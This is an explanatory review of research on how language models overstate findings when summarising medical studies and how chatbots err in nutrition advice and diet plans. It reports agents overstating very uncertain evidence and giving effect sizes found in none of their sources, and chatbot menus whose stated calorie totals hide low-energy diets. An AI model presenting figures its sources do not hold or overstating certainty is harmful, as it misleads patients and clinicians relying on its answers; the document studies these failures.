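Grawitch's point about discussion sections is less convincing for medicine. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly each section of about 14,000 articles stated the main result. In six of the eight journals, including one on healthcare, claims were weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. No human checked the ratings, and they measure how strongly authors state a result, not how many people it covers. Even so, they suggest that a summary can match the abstract and still sound more certain than the rest of the paper. This matters because many papers are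 behind paywalls, so a model may have only the abstract.

Abstracts may also be getting bolder. *SciZoom* (2026) found that cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. Models that help researchers write could be removing these words. However, Thelwall cites an earlier count showing that such words had already become less common in *Science* between 1997 and 2021, so models can't be the whole explanation.

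Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on the models of late 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper as the text, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that this was an informal test on a single paper, which is too little to show that the problem has gone. The 2025 rates are also a poor guide to what a current model will do.

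### Favourable spin in abstracts

Sometimes the exaggeration is already in the abstract. Researchers call this spin, which *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes as reporting that distorts a study's results, usually to the authors' benefit. Authors may leave out a disappointing outcome, draw a conclusion that the data don't support, or extend a result to people outside the trial. Spin can be unintentional. Reviewers have found it in 47–71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field.

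Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin affects models' judgements. They used 30 abstracts from cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main outcomes, and versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. In one trial of a breast cancer treatment, the hazard ratio for the disease getting worse was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original abstract concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the rewritten version concluded that it was "not more effective".

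Yun and colleagues asked 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. The models' ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the spun abstracts than for the neutral versions. For clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier study, the difference was 0.71 points. Some difference is reasonable, because the two versions don't always contain the same facts. One spun abstract emphasised a favourable result in a subgroup, while its neutral version gave the disappointing overall result. But the experts rated the same abstracts, and every model's ratings differed more between versions than theirs did.

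The models could often recognise spin when asked to look for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, but the average across models was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the models that were good at this gave inflated ratings when asked only about benefit. Having a model check for spin before rating cut the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14. This specific check helped, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's general instruction to avoid inaccuracies backfired. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is only weak evidence about how to write a prompt.

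Spin also remained when the models rewrote abstracts in plain language for the public. Three models rated these summaries 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No human readers rated them. In a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, the average difference for full abstracts was smaller (1.99 points). GPT-4o had written the neutral versions in that set and may have left some of the spin in them.

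Some spin is hard to notice without specialist vocabulary. To see whether researchers have changed a diabetes trial's main outcome without saying so, a reader needs to know that HbA1c measures blood sugar control. Ajdovec and colleagues gave pairs of outcomes to four small open models and asked whether they matched. The best combination of three models was right 90% of the time, but answering "different" every time would have scored 79%. Unfamiliar terms and abbreviations were a recurring cause of mistakes in the one model whose errors they describe. Larger models would probably do better.

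### Agreement with systematic reviews

Summarising one study tests whether a model reads it faithfully. Systematic reviews allow a harder test, because reviewers have weighed several studies and judged how certain the evidence is. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit known for rigorous reviews of health care. They gave 24 models the studies behind each answer and asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, whether its effect was uncertain, or whether there were too few data.

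The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the review on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain", because they tended to choose a definite answer instead. They also did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain. Prompting them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

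Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies, but one of their results supports this less than it appears to. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer, and 41% when none did. However, it had itself judged whether each study agreed, so the 92% covers questions it had already answered correctly from each study alone. The models also had only the abstract for about two thirds of the studies, and abstracts can omit the flaws that make a reviewer sceptical. The models' failures on uncertain evidence are stronger support for the conclusion.

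In practice, someone asking about a treatment doesn't supply the studies, so Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested agents, which are models that can search the web and read what they find. The questions came from 268 Cochrane reviews, all newer than the models' training data, and the software blocked access to the reviews. Another model split each answer into separate facts and compared them with the review. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the agent covers. The score, F1, combines the two and is high only if both are high. An agent with a precision of one half and a recall of one third would score 0.40.

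The best system in the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. A newer model, gpt-6.1-sol, reached 0.411. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of answers in the main test contradicted the review on at least one fact. Jung and colleagues examined 20 records of how agents had worked and found errors in combining the evidence in 18 of them. For example, agents overstated the certainty of evidence that was "very uncertain", or gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Agents found the wrong sources in six of the 20 records.

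Tools that people already use made mistakes even with access to the reviews. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, and Google's AI Overview, which appears above search results, scored 0.384. About half of OpenEvidence's answers contradicted the review in at least one place.

A score of 0.411 does not mean that 41% of an answer is true, because a correct fact lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it, and an agent can't determine which points the reviewers chose to include. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95, but independent experts, who were not tested, might also score well below that. Two doctors who checked a sample agreed on only 69% of the precision judgements. The scores are more useful for comparing systems. SciConBench, the test's public website, adds results every month for the latest models from seven companies.

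Models have done better at appraising individual papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on 24 papers about microbes and cancer. Adding GPT-5's answers to the experts' did not change the overall level of agreement, so GPT-5 differed from the experts about as much as they differed from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model of 2025, differed from the experts significantly more. With only 24 papers, the test could have missed a modest difference between GPT-5 and the experts, and experts can agree on a wrong answer.

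## Errors in nutrition answers and diet plans

People usually don't give a chatbot a study when they ask whether a diet is healthy or request a week of menus, so the model answers mainly from what it learned in training. It can make at least four kinds of mistake. It can get a fact wrong, such as which foods contain a vitamin. It can miscalculate, so that a menu's calories don't match the stated total. It can misjudge how strong the evidence is or which of two conflicting recommendations should take priority. It can also answer without information about the patient that a dietitian would have asked for. A specialist is usually needed to catch errors of judgement, though nutrition software can catch errors in arithmetic.

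### Factual knowledge

Models do well on questions with settled answers. Bragazzi, Monica and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of AI on human nutrition knowledge*, gave four chatbots a validated British questionnaire on general nutrition. They ran the test on 10 January 2024 and compared the chatbots' scores with the scores of students and other adults who had answered the same questionnaire for a study published in 2016. The human scores below are averages.

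| Who answered | Score out of 88 |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82 |
| Dietetics students | 79.3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 79 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 78 |
| Adults with a degree | 72.3 |
| Google Bard (now Gemini) | 70 |
| English students | 67.7 |
| Adults without a degree | 65.8 |

The chatbots scored the same when the researchers repeated the test a week later, but their knowledge was uneven. Copilot earned all 18 points for dietary recommendations but only 10 of 13 for choosing healthy foods, slightly fewer than the English students. Most of the chatbots' mistakes concerned which group a food belongs to and how diet affects particular diseases. As a group, the chatbots' scores did not differ significantly from those of the dietetics students. But with a sample of only four chatbots, the true difference could be anything from about 11 points in the students' favour to 7 in the chatbots'.

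The questionnaire mainly measures recall, as Bragazzi and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether a chatbot could plan a diet for someone with several diseases. It was also published about five years before the training data for the two ChatGPT models ended, so that data may have included the questions. Later models have passed harder tests of the same kind. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models scored above 88% on examinations for registered dietitians.

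### Everyday questions about vegetarian diets

Answering a member of the public is harder than filling in a questionnaire, because the answer has to include the right warnings. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, collected from search trends, forums and health websites. Each chatbot answered each question once, in May 2026, without extra instructions. At least one, DeepSeek, could search the web, so its answers did not come from training alone.

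Five raters trained in clinical nutrition judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They rated 90% of DeepSeek's answers safe, compared with 88% for ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 Thinking), 86% for Copilot, 79% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 76% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. No difference between any two chatbots was statistically significant. The standard was strict, since an answer could count as potentially unsafe for omitting an important warning or sounding too reassuring.

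The raters judged 47 answers potentially unsafe, all of them responses to 14 of the questions. These made up about two thirds of the 70 answers to those questions. Every chatbot answered the other 44 questions safely. The chatbots therefore tended to fail on the same questions, and someone who checked one chatbot's answer by asking another would often have received a second unsafe answer.

Several of these questions asked where to get a particular nutrient, such as vitamin B12. Vegans who lack B12 can develop nerve damage. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the unsafe answers contained correct general information but were ambiguous on the key point, for instance by allowing exceptions for unreliable sources of B12. A dietitian would write that a vegan needs a B12 supplement or fortified foods, should not count on other plant foods, and should see a doctor about numbness or tingling. The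 models' errors here were mainly factual errors about which sources are reliable. Similar problems occurred with seaweed, which varies widely in iodine content, and Brazil nuts, which vary widely in selenium content.

### Questions that invite a wrong answer

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Their audit was published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, the researchers worded the questions to push the models towards misinformation or unsafe advice. The nutrition questions included "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?"

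Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Nutrition was the worst of the five subjects, with a z-score of +4.35, and vaccines were the best, with −2.57. (A z-score measures distance from an average in standard deviations, and a higher score here means more problems.) Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed questions, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine.

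The chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. BMJ Group says that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, which is probably a mistake, because Grok would then have written 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

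In *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, the Washington Post reporter Cha describes one of the audit's questions, which was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. A dietitian would challenge the assumption that there are benefits before naming any amount, since raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria and pasteurised milk provides much the same nutrients. A chatbot could fail by suggesting a daily glass, or by listing the claimed benefits beside the risks as if the evidence for both were equally good. The raters looked for this second fault, which they called false balance. Tiller told Cha that an answer by Grok about COVID vaccines had elements of it, making a scientific consensus look like an open debate. Such an answer can misrepresent the strength of the evidence even if every statement in it is true.

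The 49.6% figure is not the error rate for ordinary questions, and the researchers say their method may have overstated the problem. Jeukendrup, who co-wrote the audit, defends the method in *When AI gets health questions wrong*, arguing that real people ask questions shaped by fear, headlines and what they already believe. That is a good reason to include such questions, but nobody knows how common they are in practice.

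The models were also old. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022 and is older than the ChatGPT-4 that Bragazzi and colleagues had tested a year before the audit. Zhou and colleagues found a lower rate of unsafe answers in 2026, about 16% overall, which may partly reflect better models. But they asked less hostile questions and used different criteria, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure progress.

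### Menus that miss their target

Writing a diet plan is a harder test than answering a question because the foods have to add up to the right totals. In *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools*, Karakas, Calik and colleagues (2026) asked six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini released in 2025 for a three-day plan for people with type 2 diabetes. The request, in Turkish, specified 1,800 kcal a day and asked the models to follow national and international guidelines. A dietitian wrote a plan to the same specification, and the researchers used nutrition software to calculate what each plan contained. The table shows daily averages.

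| Plan | Energy (kcal) | Carbohydrate (g) | Protein (g) | Fibre (g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dietitian | 1,809 | 217 | 81 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,973 | 195 | 112 | 47 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 1,617 | 143 | 103 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 1,572 | 131 | 92 | 28 |
| ChatGPT-5 Auto | 1,567 | 137 | 80 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,466 | 116 | 78 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,413 | 119 | 99 | 32 |

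Karakas and colleagues treat a deviation of 10% from the energy target as clinically relevant. Only Claude's average was within that margin. It was above the target, while every other model's average was below it. ChatGPT-5 Instant missed the margin by 3 kcal, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, did no better. For compliance with guidelines, two dietitians gave Claude's plans 9 and 8 out of 10, and both gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans 3.

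The evidence that the plans contained too little fibre is weaker. Karakas and colleagues describe most of them as insufficient because they contained less fibre than the dietitian's fibre-rich plan. The guidelines they cite recommend at least 14 g per 1,000 kcal, or about 25 g in an 1,800 kcal diet. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of that by less than a gram, and the other models exceeded it. Whether the plans contained too little carbohydrate depends on the guideline. Carbohydrate supplied about 32–40% of their energy, below the 45–60% that the Turkish guideline recommends, but a joint American and European consensus report sets no fixed share. The energy shortfall is the clearest error because the request specified an energy target and most of the plans missed it.

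Newer models have made the same mistake. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets* (Dobrowolski, 2026) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot in May 2026, using free accounts as an ordinary user would. It asked each for 35-day plans for healthy young adults in Poland at 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 kcal a day. All three provided too little energy at every target. GPT-5.5's menus averaged 1,711 kcal for the 2,000 kcal target and 2,522 kcal for the 3,000 kcal target, about 15% short both times. Only nine of its 35 menus for 2,000 kcal came within 10% of the target. A person of normal weight who followed such menus would unknowingly be on a mild weight-loss diet.

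The menus did better on vitamins and minerals. Those from ChatGPT and Copilot generally contained enough of most of them, though Gemini's often did not. No menu from any chatbot met the requirement for vitamin D. This shortfall counts less against the chatbots because vitamin D is hard to get from food alone, and Dobrowolski had no menus by dietitians for comparison.

### Menus that misstate their contents

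A patient can't see that a diet plan provides too little energy if the plan states the wrong total. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* (Çalık, Demiray and colleagues, 2026) compared the totals chatbots stated with those nutrition software calculated from the same foods. The researchers, several of whom had also worked on the diabetes study, used the records of six real women with polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, the proposed new name for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that often involves insulin resistance. In March 2026 they asked each of four free chatbots three times for a three-day plan for each woman, which produced 216 daily menus.

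To calculate a menu's energy, a model has to multiply the weight of each food by its energy per gram and add up the results. Errors for individual foods can offset each other, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's were mostly overestimates, and it overstated the energy in its menus by 531 kcal a day on average. All six Gemini plans that experts reviewed listed at least 1,400 kcal a day but provided less than 1,200. Çalık and colleagues call such plans "masked low-energy" and say that intakes below 1,200 kcal a day call for professional supervision. A dietitian would have checked the menu with nutrition software, then added food or corrected the total. The foods in such a plan may be sensible even though the arithmetic is wrong.

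Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest percentage error for energy, 10.6%, but a fairly small error in total energy can hide larger errors in individual nutrients. On average, the model understated fat by 27 g and protein by 16 g and overstated carbohydrate by 31 g. Fat provides about 9 kcal per gram and the other two about 4, so the errors were −244 kcal from fat, −65 kcal from protein and +124 kcal from carbohydrate. These partly cancel, leaving an understatement of about 184 kcal. No chatbot was the most accurate for every nutrient. The one labelled ChatGPT-4 on the website did best on protein, and Mistral 2.0 on fat.

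Two independent dietitians scored the first plan for each woman without knowing which chatbot had written it. The median score was 92.5 out of 100 for Claude's plans and 62.5 for Gemini's. The dietitians also checked the plans for warning signs, such as very low energy content or an unusual share of fat. They agreed on 28 warning signs in Gemini's six plans and on seven to nine for each of the other chatbots. They confirmed no case in which a chatbot recommended a dose of a drug or supplement. The ranking of the chatbots is uncertain because the study covered only six women from one clinic, and the differences in score between pairs of chatbots were not statistically significant.

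### Different plans for the same patient

Çalık and colleagues made every request three times, so they could also test whether a chatbot gave the same woman similar plans. They used the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when repeated plans for one woman are much more alike than plans for different women, and near 0 when they are about equally alike. ChatGPT-4 reached 0.76 for energy. The other three chatbots stayed below 0.5 on every nutrient, and some of their values were negative.

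Varying the foods would be acceptable, since variety helps people keep to a diet, but the changes in energy and nutrients are a concern because nothing about the patient had changed. However, the measure also depends on how much the women's needs differed. If all six needed about the same amount of energy, even small changes between repetitions would produce a low value. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.96 for ChatGPT-4's energy figure.

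### Missing information about the patient

The diabetes request specified a disease and an energy target but gave no details about the patient. Karakas and colleagues report that no model responded with questions about further details, such as age, weight or other illnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's plan contained 112 g of protein a day, which could suit many people with diabetes. But diabetes often damages the kidneys, and for advanced kidney disease Göz and colleagues set a range of 0.55 to 0.8 g of protein per kilogram of body weight a day. For someone weighing 70 kg, that is about 39 to 56 g a day, so Claude's plan would provide twice the upper limit.

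A dietitian in a clinic would ask about kidney function, weight and medicines before writing a plan, because a plan with correct facts and arithmetic can still be wrong for the person who follows it. In this experiment, though, the dietitian's plan was also not written for a particular person, and its 81 g of protein would exceed the same limit. The researchers had also ruled out follow-up messages, so a chatbot that replied with questions could not have received answers. Still, the models did not ask for missing details when a user gave them an incomplete request, as many users do. Cha reports that OpenAI has since worked with more than 250 physicians to make its models, among other things, more likely to ask follow-up questions.

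### Patients whose guidelines conflict

Even with complete information, it is difficult to plan a diet for someone with several diseases, because guidelines usually cover one disease at a time. Whole grains and legumes suit someone with diabetes, but they contain phosphorus and potassium, which a person with kidney disease may have to limit. In one test of such cases that Göz and colleagues cite, three of ten earlier chatbots advised the same patient to eat both more and less protein, and none of the ten was more than 50% accurate.

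In October 2026, Göz and colleagues tested nine models on 76 invented patients, presenting each case in both English and Turkish. Each patient had one to three of six conditions: type 2 diabetes, kidney disease, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and coeliac disease. The prompts included the patient's diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results. The models had to give daily targets, a one-day menu and an explanation of what needed special care.

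The researchers wrote a checklist for each patient, based on published guidelines and on rules that a dietitian had reviewed and corrected. An item might require a certain range of protein, forbid bread in a gluten-free menu or state how to settle a conflict between two guidelines. Safety items and the main targets counted double, and a partly satisfied item earned half its points. A conflict counted as resolved only if the answer fully satisfied the item. Other language models graded the answers, and none of the regular judges graded answers from its own developer's models. The dietitian checked 300 of the verdicts without knowing which model had written each answer, and agreed with 90% of them.

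The table gives the English results for seven of the models. The last column shows the share of answers in which most judges found a clinical hazard, such as potassium advice that ignored the patient's blood pressure medicine.

| Model | Checklist covered | Conflicts fully resolved | Answers with a clinical hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 80% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 89% | 0% |
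| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 75% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 64% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 67% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 5% | 30% |

Across both languages, the five proprietary models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) covered 81% to 92% of the checklist and fully resolved 57% to 89% of the conflicts. They did about as well in Turkish as in English. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest leading models in any of these nutrition tests, ran on a low reasoning setting and may do better on a higher one. Llama 3.3, from 2024, resolved almost no conflicts, and two small models adapted to Turkish resolved none.

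In English, the nine models together covered about as much of the checklist for patients with three conditions (72%) as for patients with one (71%). They left out needed advice much more often than they recommended something dangerous. Across both languages, they fully satisfied 94% of the items about what to avoid, but only 52% of those about what to include and 48% of those about conflicts.

One of the invented patients is a 46-year-old woman who weighs 91.5 kg and has obesity and kidney disease. Under the study's rules, she uses about 2,060 kcal a day. For obesity alone, a dietitian would subtract 500 to 750 kcal, which gives a target of roughly 1,310 to 1,560 kcal. With kidney disease, eating too little can cause malnutrition, so the rules set a minimum of 25 kcal per kilogram of adjusted weight. Her adjusted weight, which is between her ideal and actual weights, is 66.7 kg. The minimum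 is therefore 1,668 kcal, and the checklist accepts targets from 1,668 to 1,868 kcal.

GPT-6 Luna recommended "About 1500 kcal/day to support gradual weight loss", which would be a good target for a patient with obesity alone. The model made an error of appraisal by following the obesity guideline when the kidney guideline should have taken priority. Its facts about weight loss and its arithmetic were correct, and it had all the information it needed. In the same answer it resolved the conflict over protein correctly, recommending about 50 g a day where obesity alone would have called for at least 67 g. A dietitian would have combined that protein limit with about 1,700 to 1,850 kcal a day, slow weight loss and checks for malnutrition.

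Two of the three judges considered the 1,500 kcal target a safety-critical error. It is only 10% below the accepted range, and Göz and colleagues describe errors of this type as a risk over time rather than an immediate danger. They also accept that other targets could be correct where guidelines leave room for judgement. The judges found safety-critical errors, which included targets like the 1,500 kcal one as well as clinical hazards, in 5% to 8% of the answers from the GPT and Claude models. Those rates are approximate because all three judges agreed on whether an answer contained such an error in only 45% of cases across all the models.

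No dietitian answered the 76 cases, so nobody knows whether a professional would resolve more or less than 89% of the conflicts. Real patients would also be harder, since their records are often incomplete or contradictory. The judges graded each answer as written, without recalculating its menu, so the study can't show whether a one-day menu from GPT-6.1 Sol contains the stated amount of energy.

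## Whether the errors show missing understanding

Errors like these can seem to prove that language models don't understand nutrition science. The argument has two premises:

1. Language models make errors on specialised content.
2. A system that understood the field would not make these errors.

If both are true, language models don't understand the field. Both need qualifying.

### Whether models still make these errors

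The first premise is itself a generic statement, with no rate, date or named model. The tests support narrower claims, for example that Llama 3.3 gave 89 of 100 medical abstracts a generalised conclusion in March 2025. That result is weak evidence about a model released a year and a half later. When Göz and colleagues tested diet plans in October 2026, Llama 3.3 resolved almost none of the conflicts between guidelines, while GPT-6.1 Sol resolved most of them.

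Some recorded errors are also partly due to the test. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for scholarly references and checked whether the papers existed using software from a company Smith co-founded. People rechecked about 300 of the verdicts and found 17 real papers that the software had failed to confirm. Each of those references contained a mistake, such as a wrong year, so the models deserved partial credit. In nutrition, Karakas and colleagues' verdict that most of the diabetes menus were low in fibre was similarly doubtful.

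### Whether experts would avoid them

Experts make some of the same errors. *Generics in science communication* cites analyses of published papers in which many scientists stated findings as generics even though their samples were small and unrepresentative. Favourable spin in abstracts also slightly swayed cancer specialists. Specialists disagree about red meat, but nobody concludes from this that one side doesn't understand nutrition.

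The premise is more plausible as a claim about how often a system errs. In tests by Yun and colleagues, spin swayed the models nearly five times as much as it swayed the specialists. This suggests that the models were worse than the specialists at critical appraisal, but not that they were incapable of it.

Other errors have little to do with understanding evidence. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Dietitian* (Dergaa, Ben Othman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabricated or unsupported statements from arithmetic errors, incomplete advice and advice that doesn't fit the person. These categories come from the literature and clinical reasoning, so they don't show how common each error is. One example is grapefruit, which changes how much of certain statins the body absorbs. A model has no information about whether a user takes one of these statins unless the user mentions it. But a dietitian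 would ask, so a model that could request this information and doesn't is arguably missing some understanding.

### Unused abilities and missing ones

A model can also have an ability but not use it. One way to test for this is to change the instructions. In the spin experiment, having the models check for spin first removed about two thirds of the spin's effect, so they already had much of the ability they needed.

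A similar change did not work for judging research designs. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results and asked 12 models whether each proposed experiment could test its hypothesis. They used the conference reviewers' scores to determine the right answers. The table shows averages across the models.

| Prompt | Unsound designs rejected | Sound designs approved | Average of the two |
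| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 26% | 92% | 59% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 80% | 36% | 58% |

Guessing would average 50%. The stricter prompt made the models reject more good and bad designs alike, but overall it did not make them better at telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 50% because it rejected everything.

The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so some of their scores may reflect problems the models could not have seen. But Ho and colleagues also had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without results. Given the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 65% of the designs these researchers considered unsound. This is fairly good evidence that the models lacked some skill in critical appraisal, at least in machine learning. Nutrition studies have different flaws, and newer models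 may do better.

If understanding means reliable performance, an ability that a model seldom uses doesn't count as understanding. But failing to use an ability and lacking it require different remedies.

### Possible causes and their remedies

Several causes could produce the same wrong answer. Each makes a prediction that helps to separate it from the others.

| Possible cause | Prediction | Remedy |
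| --- | --- | --- |
| Few training documents contain the fact | Errors increase as facts get rarer, and a document containing the fact corrects them | Retrieval or more training text |
| Popular claims outnumber careful ones | Wrong answers match common beliefs, even on well-documented subjects | More careful sources in the training text |
| Abstracts are easier to obtain than full papers | Errors decrease when the model has the full paper | Access to full papers |
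| Preference training rewards broad, confident answers | A model overstates more after preference training than before it | Different rewards |
| The model has no contact with measurement or patients | Errors concern things that specialists learn in practice and rarely write down | Data from practice, or review by a specialist |
| The user left out relevant details | The answer improves when the user adds them | Follow-up questions or access to records |
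| The model miscalculates | The foods are sensible but the totals are wrong | A calculator or nutrition software |
| The test marks good answers wrong | The error rate falls when specialists mark the answers again | A better test |

A remedy for one cause of error may not fix another. Nutrition software would have corrected Gemini 2.5 Flash's energy totals, but it can't help anyone judge whether a cohort study measured smoking well enough.

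### Rare facts

The effect of a fact's rarity has the best experimental support. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, the largest model whose training text they could search, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

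Questions about rare facts might be harder for reasons other than rarity, so Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents had helped the model answer them. When the researchers gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts.

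Those models are now very old, but newer ones still do worse on subjects with few publications. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ten references on each of 24 topics, and scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

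For 16 models of known size, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives 0.46 for a topic with 100,000 works and 0.18 for a topic with 100. Size and topic together explain about 60% of the variation in the scores. The study is correlational, and it tested only references, so the exact numbers may not apply to other kinds of fact.

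A model that can't produce a rare fact may still have it stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing word and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

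GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall roughly 25–33% of them when answering immediately. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between popular and rare facts was 5 percentage points in storage and 21 in recall. When models trained to reason thought before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not stored.

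These results are compatible with those of Smith and colleagues, who measured only recall. They also affect the choice of remedy, because retrieval can supply a fact whether or not the model has stored it, while extra reasoning mainly helps with stored facts. Wikipedia is probably a favourable case, because developers tend to include it in training data. A result that appears only in a subscription nutrition journal is more likely to be missing from the model altogether.

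Missing facts do not explain most errors of judgement. Dergaa and colleagues describe a study in which models correctly answered 84% of the questions on a nutrition test. In practical scenarios, dietitians judged that the models' answers fully met between 8% and 38% of the requirements, depending on the scenario or measure. "Fully met" is a strict standard, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest knowing the facts was not enough. The web-searching agents that Jung and colleagues examined also failed more often at combining evidence than at finding the right sources.

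### Popular claims and missing papers

Popular nutrition claims probably outnumber careful ones in training text. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that repetition helps a model learn a fact, and Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which common knowledge interfered with the recall of related but rarer facts. A model might therefore produce "red meat causes cancer" even though it has stored a more careful statement about processed meat and dose. But these experiments tested simple facts, so applying their results to disputed nutrition claims is conjecture. A direct test would be to train the same model on two mixes of nutrition text that differ only in how many careful sources they contain.

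The number of false claims online can't fully explain the errors. Vaccines attract a great deal of misinformation, yet chatbots did best on vaccines in Tiller's audit and worst on nutrition. One possible reason is that health agencies have published many clear statements about vaccines, while official nutrition advice is sometimes inconsistent.

Even careful sources would leave some bias, since scientific papers have their own. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models overestimate the chance that an experiment will succeed because journals mostly publish successes. It proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available when the trials began, but reports no results.

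Chin-Yee similarly told Utrecht University that models may inherit broad claims from their training texts. Peters replied that many of the articles in their experiment made no broad claims, but the summaries did. The models could still have learned the tendency to make broad claims from millions of other texts, and it would be most visible when they summarise an article that makes none.

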